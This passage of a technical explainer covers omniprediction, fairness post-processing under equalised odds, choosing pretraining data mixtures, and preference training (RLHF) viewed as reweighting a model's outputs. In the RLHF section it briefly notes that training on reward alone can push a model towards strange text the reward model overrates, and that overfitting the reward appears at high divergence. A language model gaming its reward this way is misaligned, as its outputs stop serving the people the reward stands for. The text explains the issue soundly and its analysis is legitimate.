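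Gopalan and colleagues define an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a comparison class $C$. For every loss in the family, a formula turns the omnipredictor's outputs into actions that do nearly as well as the best model in $C$ for that loss. The best model can be a different one for each loss, while the omnipredictor stays the same and needs no further data. If $\ell(y,t)$ is the loss from action $t$ when the outcome is $y$, the formula is

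$$k_\ell(p)=\arg\min_t\,\big[p\,\ell(1,t)+(1-p)\,\ell(0,t)\big].$$

This treats the output as a true probability and picks the best action, as the doctor does when she applies her threshold.

The theorem covers losses that are convex in the action. For each outcome, the loss must also come within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum at some point in a range of actions where its slope is at most $B$. Squared error, log loss in terms of log odds, and absolute error with any pair of weights on misses and false alarms qualify with $\varepsilon=0$. If the model is multicalibrated for $C$ to within $\alpha$, its adjusted outputs have an expected loss at most $2\alpha B+\varepsilon$ above that of the best model in $C$.

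The proof looks at one cell at a time and compares the omnipredictor with some model $c$ in $C$:

1. Replace the outputs of $c$ for sick patients by their average, and do the same for healthy patients. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the expected loss.
2. Multicalibration makes these two averages nearly equal, so replacing both with a single action for the whole cell adds very little loss.
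3. The best single action for a cell with pneumonia rate $p$ is $k_\ell(p)$, which is the action the omnipredictor already takes.

The bound gets weaker as the costs become more extreme. If a miss costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, then $B=99$, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 false alarms per patient requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0005. A strong preference for avoiding one kind of error therefore requires a more precise model, even if that preference isn't used in training.

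Unlike Gans's separation theorem, this result makes no assumption about learning costs or about which of two models is more informative. But it guarantees only a match with models in $C$, and it requires multicalibration, which ordinary training with log loss doesn't ensure.

Recalibrating an ordinary model may not be enough either. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0.1 and 1, in which the probability of the outcome is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct boundary is the line $x_2=x_1$. With a threshold of 0.2, it is $x_2=4x_1$. A linear model can produce either boundary, but its scores are constant along parallel lines, so no single linear model can produce both. Recalibration changes the scores on those lines but not their direction. An omnipredictor for the class $\{x_1,x_2\}$ comes close to the lowest possible loss for every ratio of costs.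 *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) studies predictors restricted to linear scores, which earlier work on omniprediction does not require.

The choice of $C$ also limits the guarantee. Suppose a patient has three yes-or-no symptoms, all eight combinations are equally common, and the disease is present exactly when the number of symptoms is even. No symptom on its own correlates with the disease, so a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated for all linear functions of the symptoms. Any rule that uses only this score is wrong half the time, but diagnosing everyone with at least two symptoms is right for six of the eight combinations. That rule applies a cutoff to a linear function, and multicalibration for linear functions doesn't cover such rules. An engineer who wants to match them has to include them in $C$.

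*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that also covers non-convex losses. The theorem replaces multicalibration with two weaker conditions, ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires the model's errors to average zero when weighted by each function on a list, but it doesn't require this separately at each score. The list has to reflect the losses as well as the models in $C$.

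### How much data this takes

The 2021 theorem needs a number of examples that grows with the complexity of $C$ and with some power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the total allowed error. The power matters a great deal in practice, and recent work has reduced it:

| Goal | Examples needed, up to logarithms | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise one known loss | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
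| Omniprediction, 2023 method | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | about 1,000 times |
| Omniprediction, 2025 method | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, best possible | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8 times |

Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim obtained the 2025 rate in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*. Their result covers all bounded losses that are convex, proper or limited in how steeply they change. For these losses, preparing for every objective takes little more data than training for one. As we saw earlier, a proper loss is a mixture of losses with fixed thresholds, so their method only needs the errors to balance out above and below each threshold. This condition is weaker than full calibration, which requires the model to be right on average at every score.

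Multicalibration itself needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups can grow as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With a fixed list of groups, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, because the engineer can estimate a separate average for each combination of groups. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that even calibration plus multiaccuracy is harder than omniprediction. With $n$ examples, its error can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/5}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for omniprediction. In their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, methods designed for these stronger conditions also performed worse than methods designed directly for omniprediction.

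Okoroafor and colleagues' method produces a randomised model, so two patients with identical X-rays could get different scores. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper losses. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, then showed that deterministic models can reach the best rates for both multicalibration and omniprediction. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to more than two classes, where some properties that make the two-class case easier no longer hold.

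All these rates depend on limiting the comparison class $C$. If $C$ contains every possible model, Gibbs and Tibshirani show that omniprediction becomes about as hard as learning the true probabilities. With ten inputs, if we assume only that the probability changes gradually, halving the average error in the worst case can take about 4,000 times as much data. A guarantee for X-ray networks would need a class rich enough to include good networks, and a richer class requires more data. So the theory shows that a model can serve many objectives without needing much more data than it would for one, but it doesn't show that an ordinary X-ray network already serves many objectives.

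### Equal error rates

A fairness rule is a different kind of objective because it constrains the decisions for a whole population instead of assigning a cost to each error. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Pessach and Shmueli, 2020) divides the methods into pre-processing, which changes the data, in-processing, which changes the training, and post-processing, which changes the outputs. The fairness literature has therefore compared the same routes as the literature on error costs.

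The most studied rule in these comparisons is equalised odds. It requires the decision to be independent of a protected attribute, such as race or sex, among people with the same true outcome. Under this rule, a lender must approve the same share of men as of women among those who would repay, and the same share of men as of women among those who would default. The rule allows different overall approval rates if the groups repay at different rates.

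*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a way to satisfy the rule without changing the training. The method makes a new decision using only the finished model's score and the person's group, with randomization if necessary.

Suppose a lender's model gives only yes-or-no answers. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women. Among those who would default, it approves 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The lender can equalise these rates by following the model for all women and for a random five-sevenths of men, then approving 45 percent of the remaining men at random. The rates for men then match the 70 and 20 percent for women. This makes decisions worse for men without improving them for women, so equalised odds differs from worst-group training, which tries to raise the lowest group accuracy.

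With a full range of scores, the lender can choose a threshold for each group and needs less randomness. Thresholds and random mixtures of them can reach any point between the diagonal and a group's ROC curve, once any dents in the curve are filled in. Exact equality requires a point that both groups can reach, and the lender picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this method is nearly the best possible under the rule if the original scores are close to the true probabilities.

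### When correcting afterwards fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which the correction fails badly. In a numerical version of it, half of all applicants repay. Belonging to group 1 predicts repayment correctly 90 percent of the time, and high income does 80 percent of the time. Among people with the same outcome, income and group are unrelated.

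A lender trains a yes-or-no model to make as few errors as possible, and the resulting model approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It is wrong for 10 percent of applicants. It ignores income because group membership predicts repayment better whenever the two disagree. The post-hoc method can then use only group membership. To satisfy equalised odds, it has to approve the same share of both groups regardless of who will repay, so it is wrong for half of applicants. Approving everyone with a high income would satisfy the rule and be wrong for only 20 percent.

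The failure comes from what the first model discarded. If the lender trains with log loss or squared error and places no limit on the model, income still affects the scores:

| Group | Income | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.97 |
| 1 | Low | 0.69 |
| 0 | High | 0.31 |
| 0 | Low | 0.03 |

With thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, the lender now approves exactly the applicants with high incomes. This is the best rule under equalised odds, and it requires no change to the training.

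A good loss doesn't help if the model is too limited. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues allow a linear model only one input and train it with squared error. The trained model uses group membership and ignores income. With the same numbers, correcting its outputs afterwards leaves a squared error of 0.25, the same as predicting 0.5 for everyone, while the best fair model has an error of at most 0.16.

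Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness generally has to be imposed during training, though their own method still ends with a correction. It first trains under an approximate version of the fairness rule, then uses new data to reduce the remaining difference between the groups. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard, so in practice an engineer has to train on a relaxed version of the rule.

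### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such failures happen on real data. They trained 11,000 models across eleven test scenarios. The data came from a survey of medical spending and five prediction tasks based on US census surveys, including income, employment and health insurance.

The study compared 20 methods in each scenario. Four were standard models: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with five fairness methods that change the data or the training. Each method had 50 randomly chosen settings, giving 1,000 models per scenario. In the main experiments, the protected groups were four racial categories.

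One of two problems Cruz and Hardt identify in earlier comparisons is that researchers usually corrected outputs until the error rates were exactly equal, but let the training methods satisfy the rule only roughly. The training methods could therefore look more accurate because their constraint was looser. Cruz and Hardt measure the violation as the largest difference between any two groups in either error rate. They then calculate the most accurate group thresholds for each permitted violation $r$, so that methods can be compared at the same $r$.

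Earlier studies also compared fairness methods built on different underlying models, so one method might perform better because it started from better scores. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing". They take a model trained for fairness and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring the fairness rule. This shows how much predictive information the model's scores contain.

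In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and selected the most accurate on validation data. They then adjusted this one model's thresholds to each level of $r$ and compared the results with all the original models on separate test data. At every level, the adjusted model matched or beat the others, within 95 percent confidence intervals. The selected model was often far from fair before adjustment. On the income task, its error rates differed by 0.38 between two of the four groups.

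This is strong evidence that thresholds are enough once the scores are good, but weaker evidence for leaving fairness out of training, because the selected model could come from any of the 20 methods. In the main experiments, the selected model was an ordinary gradient boosting model on two of the five census tasks and came from a method designed for fairness on the other three. Cruz and Hardt infer that those fairness methods had found more accurate scores, and suggest that extra computing time may be one reason. One of them took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

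The data also favour correction after training. Gradient boosting works very well on tables of this kind, and Cruz and Hardt think its scores are probably close to the true probabilities, which is the condition in the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, so we can't infer from their result whether thresholds can correct an X-ray network that has failed to learn the signs of disease in a small group.

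### Thresholds that depend on the group

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan made an economic case for the same policy in 2018. A college may want its students to do well and also want to admit more students from a disadvantaged group. However many places it gives each group, it does best to admit the applicants in that group with the highest predicted performance. Its concern for fairness changes the number of places, and so the threshold for each group, but not the ranking within a group. The college should therefore use the most accurate predictor available, with group membership as an input if that improves the predictions, and apply the fairness constraint when making decisions.

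The argument assumes that the college cares only about who gets in and how they perform. Some people object to using race in the decision at all, whatever the result, and the law may forbid it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who used separate cutoffs by race on such a test to equalise error rates would violate the act. The rules differ between countries and between hiring, lending and medicine.

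In practice, the decision-maker may also not know which group a person belongs to. In the lending example, the lender then can't apply the two thresholds. With the four probabilities in the table, a single threshold for everyone satisfies equalised odds only if it approves everybody or nobody.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) deals with a milder version of this problem, in which the designer sees only a deliberately scrambled record of each person's group. Its method first trains a model without the group, then uses the scrambled records to correct the outputs, accounting for the scrambling. This protects privacy, but the correction still treats people differently according to their recorded group.

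Training under a fairness constraint can avoid this, because the engineer needs group membership for the training examples but the model doesn't have to take it as an input. In the lending example, leaving the group out is enough, since income has the same error rates in both groups. Usually the remaining inputs have error rates that differ between groups, so the constraint has to change how the model uses them. The resulting model may be less accurate than one with separate thresholds, and it may rely on inputs that stand in for the group, such as a postcode. A court could object to that too, but where the law or missing records rule out separate thresholds, the fairness rule has to be applied before the final decision.

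## How far can the mix of a language model's training text be reweighted?

Developers first train a language model on text from many sources, such as web pages, code, books and mathematics. They call this stage pretraining, and they decide what share of the text comes from each source. If source $i$ has a share $h_i$ and the model's average log loss on it is $L_i$, training minimises

$$L=\sum_i h_iL_i.$$

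A source's share is therefore a weight on its loss. A developer who cares more about code than about forum posts can raise the share of code, much as the hospital raised the weight on pneumonia. Developers can also set a share to zero, as they do when they remove harmful text.

The supply of each kind of text limits how far its share can rise. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens (words or word fragments), of which 1 percent are mathematics, and has enough compute to train on a trillion tokens. Raising mathematics to 20 percent means training on 200 billion tokens of it when only 10 billion are available, so each available token is used 20 times. About a fifth of the other text is left out, and the effective sample size falls to about 22 percent of the total by the earlier formula.

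### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value in training. Training on a dataset four times was almost as good as training once on a dataset four times as large. Further passes brought meaningful gains up to about the sixteenth, after which the returns fell very fast.

In their model, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) restates, the $k$-th reading is worth $(1-\delta)^{k-1}$ times the first. If $\delta$ is 1/16, which roughly fits their results, reading the mathematics 20 times is worth the same as reading 11.6 times as much new text once. More readings can never raise that multiple above 16.

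A limit on how many times the model reads a source also limits that source's share of the training text. With up to four readings, mathematics can make up at most 4 percent of the trillion tokens, and with up to 16 readings, at most 16 percent. If the training budget grows to ten trillion tokens but the source stays the same size, these limits fall to 0.4 and 1.6 percent.

The formula describes only diminishing returns, but heavy repetition can make a model worse. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studied a scarce source mixed with plentiful text. As repetition increased, the loss on the scarce source fell and then rose sharply. The plentiful text let the models tolerate more repetition, though less so for larger models. Using a larger source of slightly worse text consistently beat repeating a small, excellent one.

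The best number of times to train on the same text also depends on its source, so a single limit for every source is only a rough guide. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and found that the sources with the lowest final loss benefited from the most repetition.

### Choosing shares with a small model

Early developers chose shares by hand. The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, came with shares its makers set by judgment. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced this judgment with an algorithm based on group DRO, the method described earlier that raises the weight of whichever group is doing worst. It works as follows:

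1. Train a small reference model on the default shares.
2. Start training a second small model, the proxy, with equal weights on all sources. At each step, draw a batch in which every source is equally likely.
3. For each source, compute the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. Count it as zero on any token where the proxy is already better.
4. Multiply each source's weight by $e$ to the power of its excess loss. Rescale the weights to sum to 1, and mix in a tiny equal share so that none reaches zero.
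5. Update the proxy on the loss with these weights, then return to step 2 with a new batch.
6. When training ends, average the weights over all the steps and train the large model on text drawn in those proportions.

Suppose three sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Step 4 multiplies their weights by 1.65, 1.11 and 1, so after normalization they are 44, 29 and 27 percent. Unpredictable text gains little weight because both models do badly on it, which keeps its excess loss small. The weight shifts to text that the reference model has learned to predict and the proxy hasn't.

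Using a 280-million-parameter proxy model, the algorithm raised the share of general web text in The Pile from 11 to 61 percent and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. Xie and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new mixture. Its loss was lower than the baseline's on all 22 sources, including those whose shares the algorithm had cut. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the shares took 8 percent of the compute needed to train the large model.

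A model can improve on a source even when that source's share of the training text shrinks. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that the text replacing them teaches the model things that help on all sources. The result also depends on the baseline, because shares set by hand may leave a lot of room for improvement.

The proxy itself did much less well. At one billion parameters, it had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. A third model of that size, trained on text sampled in the proportions the proxy had produced, beat the ordinary model on 19. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy did worse than the third model because its weights were applied to the loss rather than to the sampling. A source with 60 percent of the weight still supplies only about one in 22 of the proxy's examples,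 so a few examples dominate each step, as the pneumonia images did in the X-ray batches. The proxy's weights also kept changing during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting the loss.

### Predicting the best mixture

To choose a mixture, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, first trained 512 models, with a million parameters each, on random mixtures of 17 sources from The Pile. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from the share of each source in its training data. They used the regression to score many simulated mixtures and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. Training all 512 small models took about 2 percent of the compute for one model with a billion parameters.

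Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fit a formula that also includes the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L=E+\frac{1}{\sum_i C_ih_i^{\gamma_i}}+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

The other letters are constants estimated from small runs. The shares appear in a separate term, so this version gives the same best mixture at every scale. In a second version, $A$ and $B$ depend on the shares, and the best mixture can change as the model grows.

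They fitted the first version to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used it to choose mixtures of seven sources for models with 7 billion. One mixture minimised the average loss on the seven sources. Another minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text outside the training sources. These are test scores in percent:

| Shares | CORE (many tasks) | MMLU (exam questions) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
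|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 40 |
| Best for the seven sources | 56 | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| Proportional to size | 52 | 25 | 51 | 43 |

The target mattered as well as the formula, and optimising for OpenHermes gave better results than optimising for the training sources. On ARC-Challenge, the proportional shares did best. The runs used to fit the formula took about four times as much compute as one of the large models, though Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 different mixtures are enough. They assume an endless supply of new text from each source, so their formula can't be used to predict when raising a scarce source's share becomes harmful.

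Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) add that limit in *Olmix*. Their method, developed for the open Olmo 3 language models, fits a regression to small training runs and then searches only among mixtures that keep repetition under a cap. The cap changed the chosen mixture considerably without hurting performance. In a test with billion-parameter models and sources that changed during development, the method improved average results on 52 tasks by about 12 percent over mixing sources in proportion to their size. Its best mixture matched the proportional mixture's final performance in a third of the training steps.

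### Comparisons with simple mixtures

Learned mixtures don't always beat simple ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DoReMi's mixture gave an average score of 46.8, compared with 45.1 for the hand-set mixture. Training on the web text alone also gave 46.8, without any search. RegMix did slightly better, at 47.3. The comparison may be unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues rescaled its published shares for the 17 sources still available.

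*Aioli* (2024) tested several methods on different sets of sources. None consistently achieved a lower average test perplexity (the exponential of log loss) than giving each source an equal share, which requires no extra training runs. In one *SampleMix* (2025) comparison, DoReMi scored 53.58 and the unweighted baseline scored 53.17.

Such small differences could be due to chance. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) repeated each comparison with 12 random seeds, but it studied a later stage of training, in which a model practises mathematics, logic and science problems. Three methods that adjusted the shares during training scored 0.2 to 0.6 points above fixed equal shares, but the confidence interval for each difference included zero.

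More recent pretraining work is more favourable. *RegMix-D* (2026) changes the shares at several points during training, and all 26 versions tested beat the fixed RegMix mixture at a billion parameters. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its own formula gave lower perplexity than equal shares, RegMix or Shukor and colleagues' formula in all four of its settings. But both results come from the methods' own developers. The more elaborate methods may also be unnecessary, since *LinMix* (2026) found that plain linear regression matched or beat more complex methods at a billion parameters.

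Simple mixtures have trade-offs too. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares giving every source an equal share, which increases the weight of small sources, with giving each source a share proportional to its size. At the largest budget, equal shares reduced the error measure from 1.22 to 1.18 on mathematics problems and from 1.07 to 1.06 on programming problems, but increased it from 1.44 to 1.53 on exam questions and from 2.52 to 3.02 on translation.

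### Facts that need a minimum share

A small increase in a source's share of the mix can also have no effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with short biographies of invented people, each giving facts such as a birth date and an employer. They tested whether the model could complete a sentence with the right fact.

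A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 percent or less of its training text. When they made up 40 percent, it recalled about 80 percent of the facts. Longer training didn't remove the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times when biographies made up 20 percent of the text.

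Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the total loss in proportion to how often the fact appears in the mixture. Using that capacity for web text also lowers the loss, but by less as the model improves on that text. The facts are worth storing only once they appear often enough that storing them lowers the loss more than further improvement on web text would. All the facts in a uniform source reach that point together, so recall rises suddenly.

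If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. The theory predicted a value of 1.28 for $\alpha+1$, and the experiments gave 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about 14 times less often.

Raising the share can lower accuracy on other tasks before it improves recall of the biographies. In the model with 410 million parameters, a 30 percent share lowered average accuracy on other tasks by about 2 points, while recall stayed near zero. Deleting half the biographies at random worked better, because each remaining one appeared twice as often. Recall rose to 37 percent, and accuracy on other tasks stayed within the limit Gu and colleagues had set. When they kept 62.5 percent of the biographies, recall was again near zero.

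Real sources contain facts of very different frequency and difficulty, so their thresholds are harder to see in the average. Gu and colleagues still found signs of these thresholds in published models: larger models generally recalled facts about less popular subjects. They also added compact summaries to real Wikipedia biographies without raising the total share of the training text that the two made up. Summaries amounting to 30 percent of the original text increased the number of facts learned 20-fold.

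### From small runs to large models

Thresholds are a problem for any method that uses small models to choose the shares. A tiny model may learn nothing from a source that would help a large one, so the small runs would give that source too little weight. Consistent with this, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that as models grew, the best share of knowledge-rich text rose, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell.

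Still, small training runs often rank mixtures in much the same order as large ones. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found nearly the same ranking of two-source mixtures at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues fitted a regression to million-parameter models, and its predicted ranking of 64 mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking for billion-parameter models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reanalysed these runs and also found that the order mostly carried over, but with considerable uncertainty because there were only 64 large models.

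Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.73 for million-parameter models. They recommend using at least 15 million parameters, where the correlation was above 0.89. Much of their disagreement with Liu and colleagues may be due to the two groups measuring different things. Liu and colleagues predicted the loss on web text, while Chen and colleagues averaged results on mathematics, code and general questions, which are probably harder for a tiny model to learn.

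A short trial run can mislead even if it uses a full-sized model. Suppose a source would be read 32 times in the final training run. In a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens and the same shares, it is read only twice, so the trial doesn't reveal any harm from the repetition in the final run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by shrinking every source in proportion to the token budget, so that each is read as many times as in the final run.

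They tested the correction by looking for the mixture of web text and a small set of Wikipedia articles that gave the lowest loss on the articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, an ordinary short trial missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, and a corrected trial missed it by 10. Extrapolating from ordinary trials at two budgets to the full budget gave a similar error of 9 points, but those trials used 19 percent of the final run's tokens, compared with about 6 percent for the single corrected trial. For a model with only 30 million parameters, the correction increased the single trial's error from 25 to 55 points.

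Training settings can mislead in a similar way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that developers usually use the same settings, such as the step size, for every mixture in their small runs. A mixture can then lose because those settings suit it badly, even if it would be best for a large model with settings tuned to it.

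## Is preference training of a language model the same as reweighting its outputs?

A developer who wants helpful answers from a language model can train it further on human preferences, or leave it unchanged and select among its outputs. In theory, both methods can produce the same distribution of answers, because the ideal result of the usual preference training is the original model with its output probabilities reweighted. In practice, selection can require a huge number of samples, training doesn't fully reach the ideal result, and scoring errors harm both.

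### From comparisons to an objective

The usual method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to score each answer so that the scores predict these choices. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard Bradley-Terry form, in which the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the answers' scores. An answer that scores 1 point higher should be preferred 73 percent of the time. Only differences in score matter, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

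The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Training on the score alone could push the model towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$. This is usually the language model as it was before this step. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximises

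$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one lets it chase the score.

### The solution is a reweighting

The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

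*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives $r(y)=\lambda\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

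Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, and $\lambda$ is 0.25:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | $e^{r/\lambda}$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 36.6 | 0.62 |

The mean reward rises from 0.46 to 0.75. The KL divergence is 0.53, so the penalty is 0.13 and the objective is 0.62. Always giving answer C would raise the reward to 0.9, but the penalty would be 0.40 and the objective only 0.50.

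*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula also covers rewards from an automatic check of correctness. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. Class weights multiply the odds of pneumonia in the same way, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.22 corresponds to a weight ratio of 99 to 1.

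Reweighting the training loss would also produce $\pi^*$ with an ideal learner, because log loss is proper. A developer could draw many answers from the reference model, multiply the log loss on each by $e^{r/\lambda}$, and train on them. For the three answers above, the effective sample size would be 45 percent of the number drawn.

### The same distribution without training

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes this sum as intractable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens.

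Rejection sampling avoids computing the sum. The program draws an answer from the untouched model and accepts it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\lambda}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. In the example, it accepts A 6 percent of the time, B 30 percent of the time, and C always. The accepted answers have exactly the probabilities in the last column of the table, and finding one takes 3.1 draws on average.

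Best-of-$n$ is simpler and more common. The program draws $n$ answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. If $F(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-$n$ returns $y$ with probability

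$$F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

With $n=4$, the three answers have probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, and the mean reward is 0.75. This is close to the result of ideal RLHF at $\lambda=0.25$. But best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so if answer C scored 9 instead of 0.9, best-of-4 would choose it just as often, while RLHF would choose it almost every time.

Researchers often plot reward against KL divergence to compare methods, and many had taken the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ to be $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. For the three answers, the formula gives 0.64 at $n=4$, while the true value is 0.56. In their example with two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$. The formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up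 twice. Otherwise, it overstates how far best-of-$n$ moves from the reference model.

The bound also implies that best-of-$n$ needs at least 60,000 draws per answer to reach a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model. A trained model can be that far from the reference and still need only one draw, although Mudgal and colleagues stop their comparisons at 10 because models with a higher divergence show clear signs of overfitting the reward.

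### Steering each token

Another method, controlled decoding, applies the preference while the model is writing. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate scorer that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward the answer will earn if the original model completes it. At each step, they multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by $e^{V/\lambda}$, where $V$ is the predicted reward after adding that token. They can combine scorers for several rewards without further training, and one scorer worked with a language model it had not been trained for.

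This is not quite the RLHF solution, because Mudgal and colleagues apply the penalty to each token separately. Suppose the first token can be "Yes" or "No", with equal probability. After "Yes", the reward is always 0.5. After "No", it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected reward is 0.5 either way, so controlled decoding leaves "Yes" and "No" equally likely. Ideal RLHF at $\lambda=0.25$ would choose "No" 79 percent of the time, because it can then favor the ending with reward 1.

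Another version of the method draws several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. It reached the same reward as best-of-$n$ with up to ten times fewer candidates, and it can show the reader the first words before the answer is finished.

Decoding-time realignment, a method from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, needs a model that has already had preference training. At each step, the program blends that model's raw token scores with the reference model's, giving them weights $m$ and $1-m$. For whole answers, the corresponding blend is

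$$\pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^m,$$

rescaled to sum to 1. This is exactly the RLHF solution for a penalty of $\lambda/m$. With $m=\tfrac12$, the three answers get probabilities of 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41, as if the developer had trained with $\lambda=0.5$. Blending token by token only approximates this, because the program rescales at every step instead of once per answer.

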